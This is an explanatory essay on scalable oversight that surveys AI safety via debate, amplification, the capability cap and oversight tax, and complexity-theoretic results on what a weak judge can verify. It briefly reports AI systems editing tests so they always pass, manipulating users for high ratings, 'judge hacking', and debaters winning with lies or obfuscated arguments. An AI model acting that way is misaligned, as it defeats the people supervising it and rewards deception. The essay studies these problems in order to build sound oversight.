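# Does requiring arguments a weak judge can check limit what AI can do?

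## How a weak judge can supervise a stronger AI

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably assess unaided. In several of its methods, an AI earns reward for an answer only when an argument for that answer convinces a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller model. The best known of these methods is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

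If an AI is rewarded only when the judge accepts its answer, it gets no reward for a correct answer that no argument could convince the judge to accept. An AI trained this way might therefore fall behind one trained without the restriction. Whether it does depends largely on how much a weak judge can verify when a strong AI supplies the arguments.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In practice the reward has to come from somewhere, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out, though textbooks usually take it as given. The model cannot learn the task without a reward, and it may learn something nobody intended if the reward is wrong.

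For some tasks a program can compute the score, for example by counting the points in a game of Go or running a piece of software against a set of tests. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) count such automatic rewards among the core drivers of recent progress in AI. They also note that these rewards easily go wrong, for example when AI systems edit the tests so that they always pass, which often happens in slightly misconfigured programming environments.

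When no program can score a model's work, people can judge it instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The raters don't need to be able to do the task themselves. For example, Irving and his co-authors note that a person may be unable to make a robot do a backflip using its controls but can recognise a backflip on sight.

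For some tasks, people cannot recognise good work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Economic policy could be judged by growth several years later, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy they can measure, and a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may do well on it by illegitimate means. If the proxy is user satisfaction, for instance, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. An AI may also learn to exploit a human judge's biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls "judge hacking".

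Mathematics now has real cases of correct answers that people struggle to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on mathematicians trying to read an OpenAI model's 166-page proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They believed the proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and software has verified it line by line. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of it will be arduous. In formal mathematics, proof-checking software can act as judge in people's place, but most other work has nothing comparable.

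*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, gives the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted, and training would require many such verdicts. But if a second AI has learned to look for flaws and points to a few suspect lines, a person can read those lines and decide fairly quickly whether they defeat the client's purpose.

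### The debate game

Debate turns this division of labour into a game with two players, whom the literature usually calls Alice and Bob. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, it runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
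5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater to raise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick the debater who "said the most useful true thing". To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates.

The fifth step makes the game zero-sum, so a debater gains by exposing the other's mistake and gets nothing for letting it pass. If the rules rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, they could agree on lies that fit together, and the judge would have no independent way to notice. The debaters also need to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, so training can use self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. Each debater chooses its own answer,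 so neither has to defend a falsehood, though researchers running experiments often assign one side to lie to see whether the honest side wins.

The method depends on what Irving and his co-authors call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true for a given judge and kind of question, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They present the claim as something to test case by case.

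The debate takes place during training. When a user later asks the finished model a question, the procedure can stop after the second step, in which the model gives its answer, without a debate. The rules also don't dictate how the model works internally, just as the rules of Go don't dictate the design of a network that plays it. So a model trained by debate need not be slower or more long-winded in use. The judge's limits can still affect which answers the model learns to give, and Irving and his co-authors raised the worry that debate might leave agents weaker than other training would.

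### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose DeepMind's AlphaZero recommends a Go move to a novice. The novice can't tell whether the move is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, and judging it directly would take a player about as strong as AlphaZero. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move, the first copy answers that, and so on to the end of the game, the novice only has to confirm that both sides followed the rules and then count the score.

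The finished game is evidence about the disputed move because both players were strong. If the move had been a blunder, a strong opponent would probably have punished it. A novice judge would learn almost nothing about the move from the same game between two beginners. With strong players, the judge can rely on the opponent's skill to test the move, and only has to do the final count.

Irving and his co-authors apply the idea to ordinary argument with the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which swings the judge to Alaska, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Stopping when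 the judge first felt sure would have ended the debate before Alice mentioned the passport.

The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would be a million paths, but the judge hears only six statements. As in Go, that one path can represent the whole tree if each player chooses the strongest option at every turn. So if Bob raised the objection about temperature instead of a dozen others, the judge may assume that the others would have helped him less.

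This is also why a debater who changes her answer loses. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, which is warm and needs no passport for an American, she loses because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, even though Hawaii may be the best destination of the three. The rule seems harsh by the standards of human conversation, but it is meant to teach debaters to open with their best answer. Following a single path of argument works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence added together. One debater can then summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, though Irving and his co-authors were unsure that this gives the right result in general.

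Amplification, a related method from the same year, uses cooperation instead of debate. A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into subquestions, a step called decomposition. Copies of the current AI answer those, and the person combines the results. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person could divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. These can be split further, down to whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The AI then trains to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant for the next round, in which the person can take on somewhat harder questions. Like debate, decomposition serves only to produce the training signal. Christiano and colleagues discard it after training, and the trained model may solve the problem in an entirely different way.

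### Completeness and soundness

Ideally, any such procedure would have two properties from the theory of proofs. *Completeness* means that a correct answer can win before the judge, and *soundness* means that an incorrect answer cannot. Li and colleagues state both for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness requires that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules honestly, whatever Alice does.

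A judge can achieve perfect completeness with no soundness by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness with no completeness by rejecting every claim. An answer is *checkable* for a particular judge when there is an argument for it that this judge accepts if the answer is right and would reject if it were wrong. The objection that debate holds AI back concerns completeness, because some correct answers may have no such argument. Safety depends more on soundness, because an AI that wins a debate with a lie is rewarded for it.

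In the first experiment on debate, Irving and his co-authors used a small image classifier to judge debates about images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only six pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. From six random pixels, the judge correctly identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images and lost on the other 11.1%.

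In many of the lies that succeeded, the dishonest player passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let players reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player looking at a 5 could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The judge could presumably have used this decisive evidence, but the rules gave the player no way to present it. Different rules might have let the same judge decide some of those games correctly.

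### Polynomial time, P and NP

To draw general conclusions about what a judge can check, theorists replace the person with an algorithm and use computational complexity, the study of how the work in solving a problem grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes, even in the worst case, grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, comparing every name on a list of 100 with every other name takes fewer than 100², or 10,000, comparisons. Examining every subset of those names would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and they model the weak judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, which can follow a procedure but cannot search through exponentially many possibilities.

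*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. Whether a number is prime is one of them, but this was not known until 2002, when three computer scientists in Kanpur, India, found such an algorithm (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every true "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and no certificate can make the algorithm accept a false "yes". These two requirements are simple forms of completeness and soundness. One example is whether a delivery driver can visit every stop and return to the start within a given distance. Finding such a route may be very hard, but anyone given one can confirm that it visits every stop and add up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. It is still unknown whether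 the two classes are the same, even after the AI results of autumn 2026 on related problems, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains.

A certificate of this kind can prove only a "yes" answer. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anybody with the data could verify its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single processor, to show that no shorter route existed.

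Irving and his co-authors match these classes to ways of supervising an AI. A judge who answers questions alone corresponds to P, and a judge who checks a single AI's answer corresponds to NP. Adding a second debater lets the judge decide harder questions, and longer debates reach even larger complexity classes. The researchers offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical training to reach the theoretical limits. In a debate where Alice claims that her route through Sweden is the shortest, Bob has to produce a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up two lists of distances. If Bob can't produce one, Alice wins, but the judge can trust that result only if Bob would have found a shorter route had one existed.

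## The argument for a capability cap, premise by premise

Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave this example in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. People could build it anyway and see how it turns out, or refuse to build what they don't understand. If they refuse, Christiano said, they end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

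Training an AI only on answers that a weak judge can check amounts to refusing all such designs in advance. The argument that this holds AI back has four premises:

1. An answer earns reward only if an argument for it wins before the judge.
2. A capable AI can find correct answers for which no argument wins.
3. The share or the value of such answers grows as AI becomes more capable.
4. Nothing else supplies trustworthy reward for them.

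The first premise describes a training rule, so developers make it true by adopting the rule. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the hope behind such a rule, which is that any answer people rely on should ultimately rest on something where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The argument also assumes a judge who is hard to fool, because a judge who accepts every argument imposes no cap.

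The other three premises are claims about AI and the world, and any of them could be false. Early writing on debate was mostly about the second premise, whether there are many correct answers that no argument can convince the judge to accept.

### What follows from the premises

One conclusion is that there is a *capability cap*, meaning that some correct answers can never earn reward under a given judge, no matter how much computing power is available. The first two premises are enough to establish this if "no argument wins" means that no possible argument could win. If a winning argument exists but the AI lacks the computing power to find it, a larger AI might still earn the reward.

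The argument also leads to a claim about the *oversight tax*, which is the performance an AI loses, or the extra computation it needs, because its answers must be checkable. The claim that this tax keeps growing through lost answers depends on all four premises. Let *V* be the total value of the correct answers that an AI of a given capability could learn to give without the restriction, and let *u* be the share of that value in answers for which no argument wins. Training that rewards only checkable answers can then reward at most (1 − *u*)*V*, so it misses at least *uV*. The second premise is that *u* is above zero, and the third is that *u* or *uV* rises with capability. The fourth is that the missing value can't be recovered by other means, such as rewarding answers for their results.

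It matters whether the loss grows in amount or as a share of *V*, as some invented numbers show. Suppose *V* rises from 100 to 1,000 as AI improves. If *u* stays at 5%, the loss rises from 5 to 50, but the supervised AI still captures 95% of the value. If *u* rises to 50%, the supervised AI captures only half the value, but that half is worth 500, more than five times the 95 it captured before. So a supervised AI can fall further behind an unrestricted one while still improving a great deal. Its progress would stop altogether only if it ran out of new checkable answers, which none of the four premises implies.

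Requiring checkable arguments can also impose a tax without capping what AI can do. Suppose every correct answer has a winning argument, but working out the argument takes ten times as much computation as working out the answer. No answer is out of reach, but a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a weaker AI.

The argument also assumes that an AI will not learn to give answers that training never rewarded. But the AI might apply what it learned on checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Whether people could trust it on the uncheckable ones is part of the dispute over the fourth premise.

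Falling behind matters mainly because AI developers compete. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that developers who must choose between the most effective AI and one that reliably does what people want will feel pressure to choose the effective one. A more relaxed view in the online discussion *The AI Debate Debate* is that if judges turn out to be unable to assess arguments far above their level, people can adjust the procedure until it works, or give up on it, without any catastrophe. A reply objected that safety without competitiveness mostly helps a developer with a very large lead, because otherwise somebody else's less careful AI may do the damage first.

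### Three ways an answer can fail to be checkable

A correct answer may lack a winning argument because the judge cannot follow any argument for it. Irving and colleagues considered conclusions that rest on several lines of evidence, which a judge may need to understand probability to weigh correctly. If the judge does not understand probability, a debater would first have to show that probabilistic reasoning is sound, and might never succeed. People could be in the same position with methods of reasoning they have not yet discovered. Making the AI more capable does not help, because the judge has to improve.

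In other cases the judge could follow an argument, but the AI cannot produce it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Bob falsely claims that the number is prime. He picks a value X and splits his claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. His opponent, Alice, knows that at least one part is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But if she could reliably tell which part to attack, she could factor RSA-2048. She can't do that, although the judge could confirm a factor with a single division if someone supplied it.

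Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Alice could set out the proof that her test works, and probably persuade the judge that a flaw in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes gave a more worrying example in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A model may trust a rule of thumb simply because it worked throughout training. In principle, Alice could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data, and Bob could challenge whichever figure was wrong. But a reasonably efficient model won't have kept those records. In theory, a developer could make the rule checkable by using more memory and computation, so the requirement is closer to an overhead than to a cap on capability, though the overhead may be absurdly large.

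Finally, the AI may produce a correct argument that looks the same to the judge as a false one. Barnes and Christiano saw this problem when people who knew physics debated before judges who knew much less. One question was what happens to the water level when icebergs containing various things melt. A correct argument about such a question can take dozens of steps, and an error in any of them could invalidate it. A false argument can be just as long and contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Either way, the judge hears one debater say that a mistake is very unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere.

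A judge in this position can accept both arguments, which rewards lies, or reject both, which leaves a correct answer unrewarded. A more capable AI might find the hidden mistake, and different rules of debate might expose it, but Barnes and Christiano had no general remedy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists solving these obfuscated arguments as one of the conditions for debate to work.

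If a debater cannot convince the judge of the answer to a question, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward it for admitting ignorance and successfully arguing that the ignorance is justified. Their example is a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a long board game. If the losing side can hold out for more than 100 moves, Alice may say that the game is too long to resolve. She then has to demonstrate this by surviving 100 moves while Bob tries to finish the game sooner. If Bob succeeds, he has shown that the question had an answer within the limit.

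If everything worked, an AI trained in this way would respond to a question beyond its cap by saying that it cannot settle it. Irving and colleagues regarded that as acceptable, whereas successful lies "could be disastrous". They also pointed out that debate would be useless if a debater could win any exchange by saying it doesn't know. Developers would notice if that happened, but it would be harder for them to notice a debater that should say it doesn't know and instead gives a confident answer its opponent cannot refute.

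### What the judge does not have to do

Nothing in the four premises limits AI to answers that the judge could have found. The limit lies at what the judge can check with a strong debater's help, which may be much further out. Nor does the judge need to understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, Bob defends the lemma, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. That inference might be whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique" follows from three statements that both debaters accept:

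- The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.

Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows and award the win to Bob. Alice can't switch to disputing one of the three statements, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They did not know whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They had a similar doubt about long debates, where a judge might have to follow 100 statements but be able to hold only three in mind at a time. In theory, holding three can be enough, just as a novice can check a game of Go one move at a time, but real judges might make more mistakes.

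Barnes described the judge's position similarly in her interview with Filan. A judge who reads one debate sees that the answer is correct if all the unchallenged claims are correct, but not why it is correct. This is a weaker requirement than the full understanding Bowman hoped for, so more answers can meet it.

Basic amplification requires more from people than debate does. A person has to think of the subquestions, so the method may fail on a problem that nobody can work out how to split up. In debate, the opponent chooses which points to challenge. Suppose the question is which vacation destination is best, and the judge can compare any two places. Alice names a place and Bob wins if he names a better one, so the debate needs only two statements. Amplification would need several layers of comparisons, and a longer list of destinations would require more layers. Irving and colleagues note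 that amplification loses this disadvantage if an AI learns to ask the subquestions by playing against the AI that answers them.

The winning argument doesn't have to retrace how the AI found its answer, either. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have reached its conclusion through tricks and intuitions. In the debate, it can either justify those shortcuts or give a different argument that doesn't use them. So a judge may be able to check an answer without knowing how the AI found it, just as anyone can add up the length of a route through thousands of Swedish towns without knowing how it was planned. But where no such simple check exists, the argument without shortcuts may be far longer than the original reasoning, and an AI that is good at finding answers may be bad at constructing that argument.

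### Early hopes and worries about performance

Irving and colleagues wrote that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, one might hope that debate agents would be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", meaning AI that developers train with no safety measures. This hope applied to debaters at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. It rested partly on an analogy with complexity theory, in which the debaters' own capacity is the only practical limit if the judge is good enough. Irving and colleagues did not claim to know whether human judges are that good.

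Irving and colleagues thought that the reassuring theoretical results might not hold for AI systems that need powerful but informal reasoning. The functor example works because the judge can apply a rule mechanically without knowing what the terms mean. But most of what people do is ordinary reasoning, which routinely uses complex concepts that nobody has managed to formalise, and debates about questions involving such concepts are much harder to judge.

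They also worried that debate would hurt performance even with an excellent judge. Debating may take more capacity than knowing the answer, which would make AI trained by debate weaker and developers less likely to use it. Debate also needs human verdicts, or a model of them, while a rival could gather experience much faster by training its AI in a simulation only loosely related to human goals. These are reasons to expect a performance penalty even if the judge can check every answer.

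However, they noted that other training methods have overheads too. Some forms of reinforcement learning, for example, train a second network that the finished system never uses. They also thought that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think and that people do it too little, so practicing debate might make an AI better at finding answers. And they questioned whether people should want answers that no one can explain. They offered no measurements for either side.

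Marius Hobbhahn made the case for a cap more bluntly in *The limits of AI safety via debate* (2022). He imagined travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince a judge, against an equally well-informed opponent, that he had played the video game Fortnite that day. The judge would first have to accept electricity, computers and the internet. Hobbhahn suggested that some concepts might be beyond a given judge altogether, and that an AI might find something obvious that no human could grasp.

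Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, replied that the judge only has to find the claim about electricity more plausible than the counterclaim, and doesn't have to understand electricity fully. He argued that a judge above a certain threshold of ability can in principle come to understand any concept through debate, however large the tree of explanations behind it. Hobbhahn withdrew the objection in principle, but still expected practical trouble with ideas that would take generations to explain.

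Shah's reply works only if the tree exists and every part of it is simple enough for the judge. That is a reasonable assumption for mathematics, but much less clearly so for a judgement that somebody has built up from long experience. The reply also needs debaters who can tell which path through the tree leads to the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano had found difficulties with this two years earlier.

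It seemed to them that human experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than those experts can write down, in a reasonable length of time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning compact, and without those concepts the same argument becomes very long. Experts also often trust the concepts because of experience and a feel for the subject, and cannot derive them from anything simpler. Filan recognised this from his father, whose only reason for a piece of advice is sometimes that it has worked well for him.

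This is an impression from running debates, and Barnes and Christiano did not measure the size of the gap. It supports the second premise for arguments of practical length, since it describes people who know correct answers but cannot make them checkable. It is weaker evidence that no checkable argument exists at all, because an expert with unlimited time might produce one. So it is better evidence for a tax than for a strict cap.

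The gap might also be smaller for AI than for human experts. Barnes noted in the same interview that debate rewards a model for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so training may push it towards reasoning that it can explain. People have never faced much pressure to do this, and may forget the steps of their reasoning because they rarely need them afterwards. Still, Barnes had concluded by then that debate was significantly less powerful than she and her colleagues had hoped, and that it would need to be combined with another method to bring out everything a model knows.

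## What a judge can verify when debaters have unlimited computing power

The argument for a capability cap depends on its second premise, that a capable AI can find correct answers for which there is no winning argument. The strongest objection to that premise comes from complexity theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle questions far harder than any it could answer alone.

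### Adding rounds of debate

Suppose a truck supplies the hospitals in a city with 1,000 roads. If it can visit them all by driving 200 kilometres or less, Alice can prove this by giving a route.

Suppose the question is whether the truck could still do this no matter which 20 roads a flood closed. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 roads, so Alice can't list a route for each. But Bob can name the 20 closures that he thinks would stop the truck, and Alice can reply with a route that avoids them. An even harder question is whether the city could reinforce 50 roads so that the truck gets through no matter which 20 of the others close. In that debate, Alice names the 50 roads, Bob closes 20 others, and Alice gives a route.

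The judge does much the same job each time, which is to check that the route is allowed and add up the distances. In the notation of Irving and colleagues, the question about reinforcing roads has the form

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z)

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge's check, and *x*, *y* and *z* are the three statements. The symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") are quantifiers. The formula means that there is a choice of roads to reinforce such that, for every set of closures, there is a route that passes the check. Alice's turns get ∃ because she needs only one good choice, and Bob's get ∀ because Alice must have a reply to whatever he picks. So the formula is true exactly when Alice can always win. Each further turn adds a quantifier.

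P (no statements) and NP (one statement from Alice) are the lowest levels of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra turn moves debate up one level. If the number of turns may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches *PSPACE*, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is very large because even a small memory can support a very long computation. For example, a 100-bit counter can step through 2¹⁰⁰ values.

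Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with enough memory for one transcript could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory. This equivalence between debate and PSPACE is much older than the idea of using debate to train AI. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* (2011), credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976.

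An AI that runs on a machine with polynomial memory cannot compute anything outside PSPACE, even if it runs for an exponentially long time. So within this model, any correct answer the AI can work out could win a debate. This is part of why Irving and colleagues hope that debate agents could be about as strong as unrestricted AI. Most theorists expect each extra round of debate to add power, but nobody has proved it, since even P versus NP is still open.

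### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the example of counting prime numbers. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but counting all the primes up to a huge limit would take far too many tests. A debate can reduce the count to a single test.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), use a small case. There are eight primes up to 20, but Alice claims that there are nine. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Their example stops at the range from 6 to 10, but the debaters could continue down to a single number:

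| Alice's claim | Her counts for the two parts | The part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 | 1 to 10, which has 4 |
| 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 | 6 to 10, which has 1 |
| 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 7, and 1 from 8 to 10 | 8 to 10, which has none |
| 1 prime from 8 to 10 | 0 at 8, and 1 from 9 to 10 | 9 to 10, which has none |
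| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 1 at 9, and 0 at 10 | 9 |

The judge has checked five additions and now only has to decide whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Wherever she had put the extra prime, some part of her count would have been false. If she had said eight and split the count truthfully, every part would have been correct and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true count at the start.

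Each doubling of the range adds only one round. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge checks about 100 additions and tests one number. The debaters have much more to do, because Bob can't tell which half is wrong unless he knows the true counts. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, for a range of that size.

Halving also works for a long simulation, such as one of a physical system that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Alice gives the state of the system at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. A simulation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. So a debate can be short even when the argument looks irreducibly long because each step depends on the one before.

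### Questioning copies of a debater

The simulation example works only if Alice can write the whole state of the system in her statement. If the state is too large, she has to describe it loosely and can later claim she meant whatever suits her.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics debates. In one, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent disputed the increase in displacement, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice. If the opponent disputed the spill, the dishonest debater used it to mean the ice and the air together. Neither meaning made the whole argument valid, but the honest debater had trouble showing this to the judge briefly.

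Their remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no access to what was said after that point, so it can't tailor its answer to the latest attack. In the iceberg debate, Bob could ask a copy of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. Either answer would show him which part of her argument to attack.

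Cross-examination also lets a judge check claims about objects far too large to write down. Suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ regions and is defined by a short program that computes whether any two regions share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask for the colours of some regions, but Alice could invent each colour to fit the ones she had already given.

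With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of a region and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows the other's question. If Alice's copies always give the same colour for the same region, their answers amount to a complete colouring. If no valid colouring exists, hers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob can ask about that pair immediately, because he is a copy of the same model and can predict her answers. If her copies give different colours for the same region, Bob can ask about that region repeatedly and show the judge the contradiction.

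According to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to *NEXP*, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every true "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. One example is the map problem, whose certificate is the full colouring.

Training debaters under these rules may be difficult. A dishonest debater benefits when its answers are consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where the players in each pair must make the same move with no secret way to coordinate. They thought this game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

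### When the judge is a black box

The judge in these theorems is a program that everybody can inspect. Nobody can write out the procedure people use to answer questions, so theorists often model human judges as a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box that answers a small question as a human would. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of an AI that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Much of the work is mechanical, but the AI must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgement. In this model, each question to the oracle counts as a use of resources.

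A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Some results about proofs do not relativise, including Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that a judge who can make random choices needs only one untrusted AI to decide any problem in PSPACE. If this theorem relativised, the second debater would be unnecessary.

Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, replaces "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and replaces "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they also have values for other numbers. For example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, "*x* or *y*" comes to −7. These extra values have no logical meaning, but they help a judge catch lies, because two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can agree at no more than ten points. If the AI lies about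 such a polynomial, a judge who tests one point chosen at random from a million will almost certainly find out.

This method fails with a human judge because its arithmetic needs verdicts on inputs that have no meaning, such as a study in which some of the zeros and ones that encode it have been replaced by 17s. A person can say whether an actual study has a clear flaw but has no answer for the altered one, and neither does an oracle. For a randomly chosen oracle, proofs from a single AI almost certainly can't cover every problem in PSPACE.

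A similar result shows that two cooperating AIs that can't communicate can prove anything in NEXP, because the judge can compare their answers, much as police compare the stories of suspects held in separate rooms. The proof uses the same kind of arithmetic and fails for the same reason.

Ordinary debate avoids the problem because the judge never has to answer a meaningless question. The debaters take turns as before, and the judge answers one normal question at the end. This works however the judge reaches the answer, so debate still decides PSPACE with any oracle. In the same way, debate with cross-examination can again decide NEXP.

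| Class of problems | If everyone can inspect the judge's procedure | If the judge is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted AI is enough | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two cooperating AIs that cannot communicate | Two competing debaters with cross-examination |

One AI is sometimes enough, even with a black box. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two AIs with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they looked for methods that need only one. No such method can be efficient for every computation. If the result depends on each of a million human judgements being correct, the judge would have to check them all. But if the result stays the same unless more than 1% of the judgements change, a lie about it requires more than 10,000 false judgements, and 500 random checks would miss them all less than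 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues built methods on this idea, and others for oracles with a simple algebraic structure. They argue that requiring this robustness is natural when people supply the judgements, because people make mistakes.

These exceptions rely on assumptions about the computation or the oracle. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory on debate treated human judgement as a black box, and argue that researchers must drop this assumption to make debate more powerful.

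### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still need more time than any person has. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how much of a debate the judge must read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, counting both the question and the transcript, and still reach the right verdict.

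Any fixed computation on zeros and ones can be drawn as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a circuit with *s* gates. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her list or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
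3. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and its two inputs in Alice's list, and checks whether they fit together.

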